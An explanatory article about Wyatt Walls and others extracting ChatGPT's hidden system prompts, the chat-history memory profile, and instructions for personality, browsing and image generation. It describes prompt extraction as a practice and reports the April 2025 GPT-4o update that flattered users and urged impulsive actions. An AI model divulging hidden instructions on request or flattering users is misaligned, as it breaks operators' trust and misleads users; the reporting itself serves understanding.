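# Wyatt Walls's extractions of ChatGPT system prompts and tool instructions

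## Wyatt Walls and the hidden instructions in ChatGPT

Wyatt Walls, who describes himself as a tech lawyer, posts on X as @lefthanddraft and publishes the hidden instructions that AI companies give their chatbots. Some are from ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022 and which about 900 million people a week were using by early 2026. OpenAI starts every ChatGPT conversation with a block of text that the user doesn't see. It includes the model's name, the current date, the tone to take and the functions the model can use.

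### How a system prompt works

That block of text is the system prompt, which the company places before the user's first message to tell the model how to behave.

A supermarket's cooking chatbot, for example, might put four lines before every conversation: the assistant's name is Basil, today is Friday 6 March, answers should stay under a hundred words, and this customer cannot eat nuts. These lines are the system prompt. When the customer types "What can I bake this weekend?", the app adds her question to the four lines and sends all the text to the model. The model writes its reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it, and produces a short recipe for lemon cake without almonds. The customer sees only her question and the recipe. If she then asks how long the cake keeps, the app sends the four lines, her first question, the recipe and the new question.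 All the text the model has when it writes a reply is its context, and the system prompt is part of that context every time.

A tool is a function the model can call during a conversation, such as web search, image generation or saving a memory. If the supermarket wants Basil to check whether lemons are in stock, the system prompt needs tool instructions, which describe what the tool does and when and how to use it. The model writes a call in the required form, the supermarket's software runs the check and adds the result to the context, and the model continues its response.

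The system prompt is ordinary text in the context, so a model can repeat it just as it can repeat the user's words. Getting a model to output its hidden instructions is called extraction, and the resulting text is called an extract. Sometimes a plain request is enough. In July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison, who has written more than fifty blog posts on system prompts, asked ChatGPT for the instructions behind its new "study mode" and got the same text on each of several attempts. Extraction is harder with other models. A model can also garble or invent text while appearing to copy it, so an extract is less authoritative than a document from OpenAI.

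### What the system prompt does not control

Training also shapes a reply. OpenAI starts with a base model that has learned to continue text, then trains it further on examples of ideal responses. The effects stay in the model whatever text the company later adds to its prompt.

From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models tended to mention goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced this to the rewards it used to train a "Nerdy" personality, which had favoured creature words, and the tendency spread beyond that personality. By April 2026, the instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, contained a line that Willison quoted on his blog: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless clearly relevant. A reader could tell from this line that OpenAI wanted fewer goblins, but not that training had caused the problem.

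People disagree about how much a system prompt can do by itself. Study mode is evidence that it can do a lot, since OpenAI said the feature runs on custom instructions it wrote with teachers and other specialists. But in July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic posts, and people blamed a change to its system prompt. Ian Bicking called that explanation credulous, arguing that small changes of wording do not make other companies' models racist. Willison, who relayed the objection, replied that even if the wording did trigger the posts, xAI must have taken a looser approach to safety than its rivals for that to be possible. That seems right, because a system prompt works on the behaviour that training has left possible.

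Filters are separate software that checks what goes into or comes out of the model and can block it. Their rules need not appear in the context, so an extract may not reveal them. They are also hard to identify from outside. In July 2025 a user of Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version, reported that it would not show its system prompt, and Willison wrote that it sometimes began to print the text before "some other mechanism" stopped it. He then added in two updates that the web page might have failed to display the markup in the prompt, or the model might have been running searches that turned up the prompt of ordinary Grok 4, but he could not tell which.

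### The parts of a ChatGPT system prompt

Extracts from different people, models and years have much the same parts. Identity and date usually come first. *ChatGPT 4o System Prompt*, a text posted by the GitHub user Zei33 (2026), opens with the model's name and maker, a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and the date 27 September 2025. The prompt includes the date because a model's training data stops at some point and the model has no clock. In August 2025, Willison tested this on GPT-5 through OpenAI's interface for programmers, where developers supply their own system prompt. He asked for the current date and got the right one. He then added an instruction to speak French and got the right date in French, so OpenAI's hidden text was still present alongside his.

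Personality instructions set the model's tone, warmth and manner. Leaked System Prompts' *ChatGPT O3 System Prompt* (2025), a copy of the prompt for OpenAI's 2025 model o3, includes instructions to match the user's tone, show curiosity and ask for clarification only sparingly. The copy is dated 5 June 2025, and nothing on it connects it with Walls.

Tool instructions go back at least to early 2024, when ChatGPT gained the ability to save notes about its users. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, Willison found that OpenAI added this feature by describing a new tool, "bio", in the system prompt. The model sends bio a message containing whatever it should remember, and that note appears in the context of later conversations. Users can read and delete these notes, called saved memories, in their settings.

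The last part is information about the user. In July 2023 OpenAI began letting people describe themselves to ChatGPT, and a developer who posts as swyx extracted the wording that surrounds the description. Willison (2023) reported in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented* that this wording included a warning that the user's details were "not relevant to 99% of requests". Since April 2025 ChatGPT has also written a chat-history profile, which summarizes the user's past conversations, and added it to the context of new ones.

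### Walls and his extracts

Walls (2025) describes himself on Bluesky as a "Tech lawyer" who "Generates plausible bullshit in 6 minute increments". Many lawyers bill in six-minute units, and "plausible bullshit" could also describe a chatbot's output. He adds that he is more active on X.

Walls tends to look for the cause of a model's odd behaviour in the text it has been given. In May 2025, people were discussing a report that Anthropic's Claude 4 might turn its users in to the authorities. Walls wrote, apparently about this, "The system prompt told it to narc". Two months later he showed two copies of GPT-4o drifting into mystical chatter when left to talk to each other. He said Claude models do not do this, but added that "context is everything".

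Walls's most widely reported find was about Grok. On 23 February 2025, in a post that the Latin Times embedded, he showed a line from Grok's instructions for handling search results: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." VentureBeat named him as the source of the screenshots and reported his worry that such an instruction might raise a First Amendment problem because Musk was then working for the US government. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real and said that an employee had added it without asking and that xAI had removed it. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, credits "several X users" with spotting the line, so Walls may not have been the only one to find it. Walls has also published a copyright notice that Anthropic sometimes inserts into users' messages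 to Claude, and the instructions for a model that Google uses to summarise Gemini's reasoning.

The first ChatGPT extraction clearly credited to Walls is a request that reveals the chat-history profile. OpenAI announced the feature behind it on 10 April 2025. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, published the request on 21 May with the note "I first saw this shared by Wyatt Walls". It asks ChatGPT to print the text under certain headings, and Willison received a detailed account of his interests, whereabouts and habits of use. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, reprinted the passage in June, including the credit to Walls. Willison credits Walls with sharing the request, but doesn't say whether Walls devised it or when he first posted it.

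On 22 May 2025 Walls linked from Bluesky to "Another extract of the o3 system prompt", which he had put on the code-sharing site GitHub. o3 was a reasoning model, trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Walls noticed that OpenAI seemed keen to protect this prompt but not the one for GPT-4o, and he was "Not exactly sure why". He guessed that OpenAI might be protecting the model's reasoning, which it keeps from users, or trying to prevent misuse, since knowing the system prompt can help people get around a model's rules. In June he wrote that OpenAI, unlike Google, filters requests for the full reasoning and threatens to suspend the accounts of people who make them, which fits his guess about protecting the reasoning.

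Fifteen minutes after the o3 link, Walls posted a request that had extracted his chat history and its metadata. He warned that it might have worked only because his history, which the profile adds to each new conversation, was full of talk about extracting system prompts. He added that the same material would be easier to get from GPT-4o.

The third item is a system prompt for GPT-5.2-Thinking, dated 13 December 2025. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who keeps large bibliographies on his website, lists it in *‘GPT-5’ directory* as "GPT-5.2-Thinking-20251213 System Prompt", under the names "Walls & GPT-5.2". Gwern customarily names a model beside the person who worked with it (he lists one of his own experiments under "Gwern & GPT-5"), and the double credit is quite accurate here because the model wrote out the text that Walls published. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz also credits Walls in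 *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, and specifies that he provided the prompt "excluding tools", so the text Mowshowitz linked to lacks the tool instructions. Even without them, the prompt started an argument about how OpenAI writes rules.

This list of documented extractions is probably incomplete. Walls posts mostly on X, where old posts are hard to search, and his comparison of o3 with GPT-4o suggests that he knew GPT-4o's system prompt well. But that doesn't show he published it, and the widely read extracts from GPT-4o and GPT-5 are credited to other people. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025, the system prompts from before and after the fix came from @elder_plinius, a well-known extractor (Willison, 2025, *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*). The alleged GPT-5 prompt of August 2025 appeared on GitHub and a day later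 on Reddit, according to Dataconomy. A shorter text, which GPT-5 receives when programmers use it directly, came from Tommy Hughes. Willison could not confirm it but suspected it was accurate, partly because similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before.

No ChatGPT extract from 2026 is firmly credited to Walls. The goblin line of that April did not have to be extracted, because OpenAI publishes the code of its Codex command-line program. ChatGPT has since moved to the GPT-6 models. The latest text that can safely be credited to Walls, from GPT-5.2 in December 2025, is about a year old.

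## The profile of the user that ChatGPT's memory adds to conversations

In May 2025 ChatGPT had two kinds of memory, and users could view only one of them in their settings. The request Walls shared made ChatGPT print most of the other kind.

### Saved memories and the chat-history profile

Saved memories came first, in 2024. Suppose a user mentions that she is vegetarian while asking for a recipe. The model uses the bio tool to save this even though she didn't ask it to, because OpenAI designed the feature to save details with or without a request. When she starts a new conversation about a dinner party a month later, the system prompt includes all her saved memories under the heading "Model Set Context", so the model can suggest a menu without meat. By September 2024, OpenAI had added a notice that tells users when a memory changes.

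The chat-history profile does not depend on such notes. OpenAI introduced it for paying users on 10 April 2025 and began giving free users a lighter version on 3 June. The security researcher Johann Rehberger investigated it by questioning o3 from two accounts, and published his findings in *How ChatGPT Remembers You* on his blog, Embrace The Red. He asked three times about very specific subjects that he had raised once, a year or so before, and ChatGPT could not recall the conversations. He concluded that ChatGPT was relying on the profile alone, rather than searching for relevant old conversations as he had expected. The profile had five sections.

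| Section | What it held | What Rehberger found in his own |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant Response Preferences | How the user likes to be answered | 15 entries, including a taste for structured formats such as code blocks |
| Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights | Subjects the user had returned to over months | 8 entries, including his tests of ChatGPT's memory in early 2024 |
| Helpful User Insights | Facts about the person | 14 entries, including his first name, his home city of Seattle and his conference talks |
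| Recent Conversation Content | The time, a short title and the user's messages from recent conversations | About 40 conversations |
| User Interaction Metadata | Account, device and habits of use | Usually 17 entries in a web browser, including his screen size and whether he used dark mode |

In the first three sections, ChatGPT describes the user in its own words and gives each entry a confidence level, which was always "high". Recent Conversation Content instead contained everything Rehberger had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. He thought the replies might have been left out because they would take up too much room and could introduce errors or hostile instructions. Willison was relieved to learn in September 2025 that they were left out. When a model gets stuck on a bug, he starts a new conversation to get rid of its bad replies, and he had feared that memory would bring them back.

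Rehberger warned that ChatGPT might have invented some of the text. In one overview of the system prompt, it listed three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened. But he checked his findings on both accounts, and the difference between them makes sense, because the one he had barely used until a few weeks earlier had only "Nothing yet." under Helpful User Insights.

### Willison's profile

Willison tried the request on 21 May and posted the lightly redacted output on GitHub as simonw (2025). The request, which covers every section except Recent Conversation Content, returned ten response preferences, five topic highlights, twelve insights and twelve lines of metadata. Some of the metadata matches Rehberger's word for word, so ChatGPT can hardly have made it up.

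The profile describes Willison as an engineer in Half Moon Bay, California, who builds data tools for journalists and is "an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans". Willison agreed that he likes pelicans but objected that he has other interests. ChatGPT also wrote that he likes "gamified approaches to problem-solving", because he had once asked it to act as a raccoon planning a covert whale rescue. All twelve insights refer to conversations between June and October 2024, but some topic highlights extend to April 2025. ChatGPT may have updated some parts of the profile much less often than others.

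The metadata listed Willison's average conversation depth as 2.5, presumably counted in exchanges. Of his past conversations, 63% used o4-mini-high, 19% o3, 9% a model listed as "gpt4t_1_v4_mm_0116", 7% GPT-4o and 1% "i-mini-m". The most common topics in his last 121 messages were "other_specific_info" (48 messages) and creating images (35). ChatGPT's records rated 30 of the 121 messages as "good interaction quality" and 9 as bad, without defining either rating. Rehberger had seen similar topic labels and inferred that OpenAI runs a simple classifier over every chat. At least one line looks wrong, because it lists Willison as active on "2 days in the last 1 day".

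Willison had noticed the profile's effects before he saw its text. Shortly after the launch, he gave ChatGPT a photo of his dog, Cleo, and asked it to dress her in a pelican costume. It also added a large blue sign behind her reading "Half Moon Bay". When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign matched the setting of his photo and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. Models can be wrong about their own reasons, but his profile did mention the town. He told ChatGPT to remove the sign and got the picture he wanted.

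The sign was harmless, but Willison thought it showed that he had lost control of the model's context, and he argued that good results depend on that control. With saved memories, he could read each note and delete the unhelpful ones, but he could not do this with the profile. The profile also spoiled an experiment in which he gave o3 an ambiguous photo of his neighbourhood to test whether it could work out the location. He realised that his earlier chats could reveal where he lived, and had to start again. Reading the profile reassured him a little, because ChatGPT had summarised his sillier conversations with "quite good taste".

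Rehberger concluded that two people can type the same words and get different answers because they have different histories with ChatGPT. If a screenshot shows ChatGPT behaving strangely, the behavior may be due in large part to the profile of the person who took it.

On 21 May, Walls granted someone's point that ChatGPT could use one item of the metadata, but he remained "skeptical that it is using a lot of the metadata", and gave conversation depth and message length as examples. His doubt seems reasonable, because a model can have text in its context without using it. The sign is good evidence that the model used what it had stored about Willison's home, but neither Willison nor Rehberger reported an answer that changed because of an average message length.

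### Surveillance, usefulness and control

Willison also worried about privacy. He wrote that credit agencies, Facebook and Google may know more about him, but he wondered whether any of them had ever released a product that could turn their data into such a readable profile. Schneier agreed, and predicted that language models would "open a whole new world of intimate surveillance".

One of Schneier's readers, Bart, was less troubled. He found targeted advertising creepier, got a lot of use out of ChatGPT, and said it has this information "because we tell it". That is true of the pelicans, but the profile also contains the user's screen size, which people don't type into a chat, and conclusions that the user never stated. Another reader, David Vandervort, had ChatGPT print his profile and then asked what it implied about his personality. He got scores on five personality traits, a correct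 remark about his libertarian streak and an incorrect one about his long attention span. According to Euronews' *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich have since trained a model to estimate the "Big Five" personality traits of 668 ChatGPT users from more than 62,000 of their chats.

Vandervort's attempt worked on 2 July 2025, but ChatGPT had already refused Bart in June and refused a third reader later in July, so those two could not read the profile in the most direct way. OpenAI did not explain the refusals, but Microsoft had earlier decided to hide similar profiles. Mikhail Parakhin, who used to run Microsoft's Bing, recalled that his team had planned to let people see and edit their profiles. In the remark, which Willison quoted in April 2025, he said the team dropped the idea because people were "ridiculously sensitive" about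 descriptions such as "Has narcissistic tendencies".

Personalisation appeals to people because they dislike repeating themselves, and many already assume that a chatbot remembers them. In July 2025 Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who led personalisation at OpenAI, gave a stronger example of its value in Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you*. She was planning a trip, and a nurse had suggested four vaccinations. ChatGPT recommended a fifth based on lab results she had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. The example also shows why privacy is hard to protect, because the memory that helped her was medical, and OpenAI had promised to steer ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless users asked it to. But when asked to draw the Axios reporter from memory, ChatGPT added a wedding ring, though the reporter's marriage was over.

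Samir Ahmed of OpenAI told Axios that users could delete any memory in their settings, delete the chat it came from, or tell ChatGPT what to forget. This was a fair description of saved memories, but users had no page where they could read or edit the chat-history profile. Rehberger thought they should always be able to inspect it. He suspected that this lack of access was why OpenAI had not yet released the profile in Europe, where the GDPR, a data protection law, gives people the right to a copy of their data.

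Users could switch the profile off or use a temporary chat, which neither draws on memory nor adds to it. Willison also worked out that archiving a silly conversation would keep it from influencing later ones. He did not want to switch the profile off, because he likes to see what ordinary users see. He wanted memory within projects, the folders in which users group related chats, so that he could learn woodworking from a chatbot playing a pangolin without pangolins appearing in his work.

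OpenAI released this on 22 August 2025 as "project-only memory". Chats in such a project can draw on one another but not on outside memories, and chats outside the project cannot draw on them. This addresses the complaint about the sign quite well if the user sorts conversations in advance, but it did not let users read the general profile.

### The 2026 redesign

That changed in June 2026, when OpenAI rebuilt the system. OpenAI uses the name "dreaming" for the background process that reads past chats and writes the profile. OpenAI's *Dreaming* dates the first version of this process to April 2025. The new version is meant to work without a separate list of saved notes. It also updates stored details as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI cut the computing power needed to serve free users to about a fifth of what it had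 been, which let it start offering them the new system too.

OpenAI tested three generations of memory. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the success rate for recalling facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The rate for following the user's preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3% over the same period, and Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the 2025 figure as 55.3%. The rate for staying up to date rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. As OpenAI describes the tests, they measure how well ChatGPT uses what it has stored, but not how often memory adds something unwanted, like Willison's sign.

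Users can now view and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says that the summary may omit details and that the sources ChatGPT sometimes lists under a reply may not include everything that shaped the reply. Those sources can now include files and connected apps such as Gmail. The "Don't mention this again" button makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up but does not delete the original source. To remove a fact completely, a user may have to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any file or email that contains it.

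Some people preferred the old list of saved memories. In a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user wrote that the list had served as a "lightweight configuration layer", a set of exact instructions that a changing summary could not replace. OpenAI lets some users switch back to the list.

The stored details that improve ChatGPT's answers can now also help choose the ads a person sees. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* lists past chats and memory among the factors. Advertisers receive only total views and clicks, and users can turn the personalisation off.

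### What ChatGPT saves

Willison's profile describes one unusual person. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) covers more people. The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their data from OpenAI under the GDPR and donated it. They searched this data for messages to the bio tool and found 2,050 saved memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 users. Their results therefore concern saved memories, not the chat-history profile that Walls's request reveals.

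ChatGPT had created 96% of these memories without an explicit request. The researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some, but 96% is too large a share for that to matter much. They used GPT-4o to label the contents. It labeled 28% of the memories as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it, though its labels matched those of human checkers only about three-quarters of the time. About 35% of participants had health information in their saved memories, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise.

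The most quoted result is that 52% of the memories contained "psychological" information. In *ChatGPT knows everything about its users*, Werdmuller (2026) repeated the figure from a Futurism article and concluded that ChatGPT would "not be a good steward of that power". But the category is very broad. Nearly three-quarters of these memories recorded a "desire", which Dash and colleagues define as including preferences and goals, so a wish for short answers could count. Other entries were more intimate, such as a fear of failure in career decisions.

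On average, 84% of the words in a memory also occurred in the user's history, which included ChatGPT's own earlier notes. The paper reports this as 84% of memories being grounded in what users had said. In a more informative check, GPT-4o compared the memories with the history and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. When one person asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved the memory "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true but still a guess.

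In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella used GPT-5 to label 12,112 memories from 766 ChatGPT users, who had explicitly requested only 0.6% of them. About 65% of the memories contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. But ChatGPT had also saved a student's database password and details of people's psychiatric medication. More than a quarter of the users had memories that identified somebody else, such as a child, a former partner or a colleague. Those people had not agreed to this and have no way to find or delete the memories.

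## Instructions for personality, web browsing and image generation

Memory makes each user's prompt slightly different, but OpenAI writes most of the rest once for everyone who uses a given model. Walls published that shared text for o3 in May 2025 and for GPT-5.2 Thinking in December. Most of the wording quoted here comes from other people's copies. Three copies of the o3 prompt appeared within two weeks of his. SokolskyNikita (2025) posted one as *OpenAI o3 System Prompt 2025-06-02*, the GitHub user asgeirtj included one in a large collection as *o3*, and Leaked System Prompts has a third without naming the extractor. All three open with the same lines about tone. For GPT-5.2, the closest match to Walls's text is a few lines that readers quoted while arguing about it. One line, about making PDFs, also appears word for word in asgeirtj's *GPT-5.2 Thinking*, a mixture of quotation and summary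 dated 1 March 2026.

### Personality and the flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised almost anything. Willison's *7 posts tagged "sycophancy"* includes his favourite example, from a Reddit user who had proposed selling literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and, by the user's account, recommended investing $30,000 in it. More seriously, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

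OpenAI watched the reactions over the weekend and changed the system prompt late on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI announced the first fix and blamed "a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Willison asked whether anyone had the prompts from before and after the fix. Pliny the Liberator (@elder_plinius) had captured both, and Willison published a comparison.

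The old prompt included "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". The new one had "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user" and an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Under the old wording, a user who is thrilled about a bad business plan should get a thrilled reply. Under the new wording, ChatGPT should be equally warm and honest whatever the user's mood, and it can still give praise that the plan deserves because such praise isn't "ungrounded".

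OpenAI told Willison that the old line had not caused the flattery, and other people reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The o3 copies from June support this, since they still contain the line more than a month after the episode. Before hearing from OpenAI, Willison had naturally assumed otherwise. He wrote on 30 April that, in the absence of a denial, he had "decided to believe" that removing the line was part of the fix.

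OpenAI traced the fault mainly to training. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said only that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The longer post explained that in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Suppose one reply to the business plan lists its flaws and another calls it genius. If people click thumbs-up more often on the second, training makes the model more likely to call the next plan genius too.

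OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked good individually, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory increased it in general. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had not used the thumbs data this way before, because it had been collecting it for a couple of years.

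The emergency wording stayed in use after the emergency ended. asgeirtj's *GPT-5 Thinking*, dated 23 August 2025, has a longer version, "Engage warmly, enthusiastically, and honestly", with the same ban on flattery. It also has a weaker form of tone-matching. The model should be "natural, chatty, and playful" by default, but it may use emojis, slang and sloppy punctuation in small talk only if the user does so first. *GPT-5.2 Thinking* keeps the ban on flattery and adds a rule against praising questions with "Great question".

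GPT-4o got a much more emotional prompt. In the copy that Zei33 dates to September 2025, OpenAI describes the model as "a warm and energetic AI friend" that should validate people's feelings without saying so. The same passage includes two safeguards that seem to reflect lessons from April: the model should "push back against harmful or incorrect ideas" and must not "encourage unrealistic delusion". Another rule keeps the personality out of anything the user asks the model to write, so a letter to a landlord, for example, should not be full of jokes and emojis.

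By GPT-5.2, much of the prompt concerns reliability. Under the heading "Trustworthiness", OpenAI forbids the model to tell users to "sit tight" while it works, because the model cannot continue in the background after its reply ends. If a task is too big, the model should deliver what it can, because "Partial completion is MUCH better than clarifications". Other rules address familiar errors by telling the model to assume that a riddle differs slightly from the version it knows and to do even simple arithmetic digit by digit.

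Readers of Walls's extract argued about this style. Dominik Peters, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained that the prompt had "only negative rules, very little guidance of what a good response would be". That is too strong if the December text resembled asgeirtj's copy, which also includes instructions to use complete sentences and a playful manner, but prohibitions do take up a lot of room. Another commenter, Thebes, objected to the line about PDFs, which requires the model to read a file of instructions but omits the condition "if the user asks for a PDF". Thebes predicted that the model would learn to ignore the line and then take the other rules less seriously.

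Many users also found GPT-5.2 cold. Ryan Pream called it "very corporate and no nonsense". The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage ranked it joint first with Claude Opus 4.5 for avoiding sycophancy, with the April version of GPT-4o near the bottom. Mowshowitz thought the low sycophancy was probably part of why people disliked the personality. If so, OpenAI got the honesty it had asked for but little of the warmth, though asgeirtj's copies of the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 prompts include instructions for both.

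### Numbers for the length of an answer

OpenAI has also tried to control the length of answers with numbers. The o3 prompt had a "Yap score". The fullest wording of this instruction is in asgeirtj's *API Models*, which covers the prompts that OpenAI adds when programmers use its models directly. Answers should "tend to be at most Yap words long", and OpenAI warns of penalties for long answers when the score is low and for terse ones when it is high. The score in those prompts was always 8192, which is about sixteen single-spaced pages, so the limit probably shortened few, if any, answers.

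asgeirtj's copy of the ChatGPT version, from 4 June 2025, has the same score. The Leaked System Prompts copy from the next day has no Yap score and instead the unexplained line "Penalty for oververbosity: 3.0". OpenAI may have changed the prompt overnight or may have been giving different users different versions.

"Oververbosity" returned in GPT-5 with a definition. In the text that Tommy Hughes extracted, reported in Willison's *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (2025), it is a scale from 1, "only the minimal content necessary", to 10, as much detail as possible with context and perhaps several examples. The default was 3, but the model was told to defer to any request for a different length. The scale is more flexible than a word count, since a level 3 answer can presumably be one line about a capital city or a page about a tax rule. When Willison asked GPT-5 to explain its oververbosity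 settings, it replied "Concise (about 3/10)". His question included the unusual word but not the number, so the reply is decent evidence that the setting was real. In asgeirtj's copies, the value is 3 for GPT-5 Thinking and 2 for GPT-5.2.

OpenAI offers programmers an official version of this control, the verbosity setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* confirms that it works at the level of the system prompt. A later prompt, which a developer posted in the forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, has no number and tells the model to "Be concise and information-dense". The developer complained that OpenAI was adding instructions on tone to applications that "don't want to chat with a buddy".

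Another number, "Juice", concerns the reasoning before the answer. *API Models* interprets it as the number of reasoning steps allowed, and lists values of 32, 64 and 512 for o3's low, medium and high settings. In the copies of o3's ChatGPT prompt, the value is 128.

### When to search the web

o3's training data ended in June 2024, a year before the copies of its prompt. OpenAI told it to search for anything that "could benefit from up-to-date or niche information" unless the user objected. The list of examples runs from politics and weather to "esoteric topics", and even a bare query such as "Apple" should trigger a search in case the company is in the news. The rule also applies to intermediate steps. If someone wants a picture of the current president, o3 should first look up who that is. OpenAI sums up its preference as "Err on the side of over-browsing".

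With this policy, OpenAI accepts slower answers to avoid outdated ones. It explains in the prompt that out-of-date information can be "very frustrating (or even harmful) to users". A model that was not trained on the past year's news has no direct way to detect what it is missing, so telling it to search only when it lacks information would probably fail.

Some searches also need the user's location. For "Best Italian restaurants", o3 should first call the user_info tool, which returns the user's approximate location, and then search for restaurants nearby. It should not thank the user for the location, and if the tool returns New York, o3 must not assume a particular neighbourhood. For questions about voting in US elections, o3 must first consult a tool that returns OpenAI's policy.

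The prompt also requires at least one or two citations for each statement based on a search, and at least 700 words in response to a request for news. Because of that minimum, the length settings are only a rough guide to how much o3 would write, and a user who wanted a quick update on an election could get a long answer.

OpenAI gave GPT-5 Thinking more detailed criteria for when to search. asgeirtj's copy lists reasons to search, including an unfamiliar term, a recommendation that could cost the user time or money, a medical or legal question, and a chance of error above 10%. The model must cite sources only for the five most important statements and for those likely to have changed since its training data ended. It may quote at most 25 words from an ordinary source and 10 from song lyrics, and by default it may paraphrase each source in up to 200 words. Reddit is exempt. The stated reason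 for these limits is copyright compliance.

For GPT-5.2, the instruction to search is broad again. According to asgeirtj's summary, the model must search for current events, for anything from around August 2025 (when its training data ended) or later, and whenever a search has even a remote chance of helping. This is very close to the o3 rule, though GPT-5.2's own knowledge was much more recent. The prompt contains more detail about how results look on the screen. OpenAI tells the model to group pictures at natural breaks in long answers and to tag every identifiable person, place and organisation, adding that these tags are always valuable and never clutter the page.

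### Image generation

The image instructions have changed most. In October 2023 ChatGPT used DALL-E 3, a separate model that users could not prompt directly. In *Now add a walrus*, Willison (2023) asked for "A super posh pelican with a monocle watching the Monaco F1". ChatGPT rewrote this as four longer descriptions, for a photo, an illustration, a watercolour and a vector image, and sent them to DALL-E 3. When he asked for a walrus as well, ChatGPT revised all four.

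Dustin Miller extracted the tool instructions behind this, and Willison reproduced them with his own extraction. ChatGPT had to write four captions that were as diverse as possible, begin each with the type of image and make at least one or two of them photos. Much of the rest was policy, such as that ChatGPT should not depict politicians or other public figures. It had to replace a named person with a vague description even if the user misspelled the name, as in "Barake Obema". If the user wanted the style of an artist who had worked within the last hundred years, such as Frida Kahlo, ChatGPT had to substitute three adjectives, an artistic movement and a medium. It also had to specify each person's descent and gender, so that people in the same occupation would not all look alike.

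Willison thought OpenAI had developed these rules over months of testing to counter "harmful or embarrassing capabilities" of DALL-E 3. He read the diversity rule as an attempt to use written instructions to correct a bias the image model had learned in training.

In March 2025 OpenAI introduced image generation with GPT-4o, which can also edit uploaded pictures. The instructions for the image_gen tool appear in the June copy of the o3 prompt and, in shortened form, in Zei33's *ChatGPT 5 System Prompt C* (2026). The model should generate a picture without asking for confirmation, unless the picture will include the user. In that case it must ask for a photo first, even if the user wants it to work from information it already has. The Axios reporter whose portrait included a wedding ring had made a similar request.

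After generating a picture, the model should write nothing. It must not summarise the image, ask a follow-up question or mention downloading. If a request breaks OpenAI's content policy, any alternative the model suggests has to be clearly different from what the user wanted. The instructions no longer include the detailed rules about living artists, public figures, descent and gender, or the order to write four captions.

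Even without them, OpenAI restricts which pictures users can make. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), dated 8 September, describes three checks around the image model. First, a language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies and can refuse it. Next, a separate safety-trained model examines all the text and images going into the generator. That model then examines the finished picture and can block it before the user sees it. OpenAI mentions "special-purpose safety prompts" at the first stage, so it still writes some of the rules as instructions, but they need not be in the prompt that a user extracts from ChatGPT.

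OpenAI tested the whole system with requests designed to produce forbidden images. With the main new model, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of the requests produced a harmless image, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% would have shown the user a forbidden image. The previous system would have shown one for 1.64% of requests, but the difference could be due to chance. The share blocked ranged from 89.1% of sexual requests to 9.2% of political ones, most of which produced harmless images. These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, because OpenAI chose difficult requests and an automated system judged the results.

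### How much the instructions control

A single sentence in a prompt can have a large effect. In documentation that Willison (2026) quoted in November, Anthropic reported testing Claude Fable 5.2 on small coding tasks. The model merged duplicated code in under 10% of runs, but in about 75% when Anthropic added a sentence telling it that it was the owner and long-term maintainer of the code. OpenAI has not published a comparable measurement for ChatGPT's prompt.

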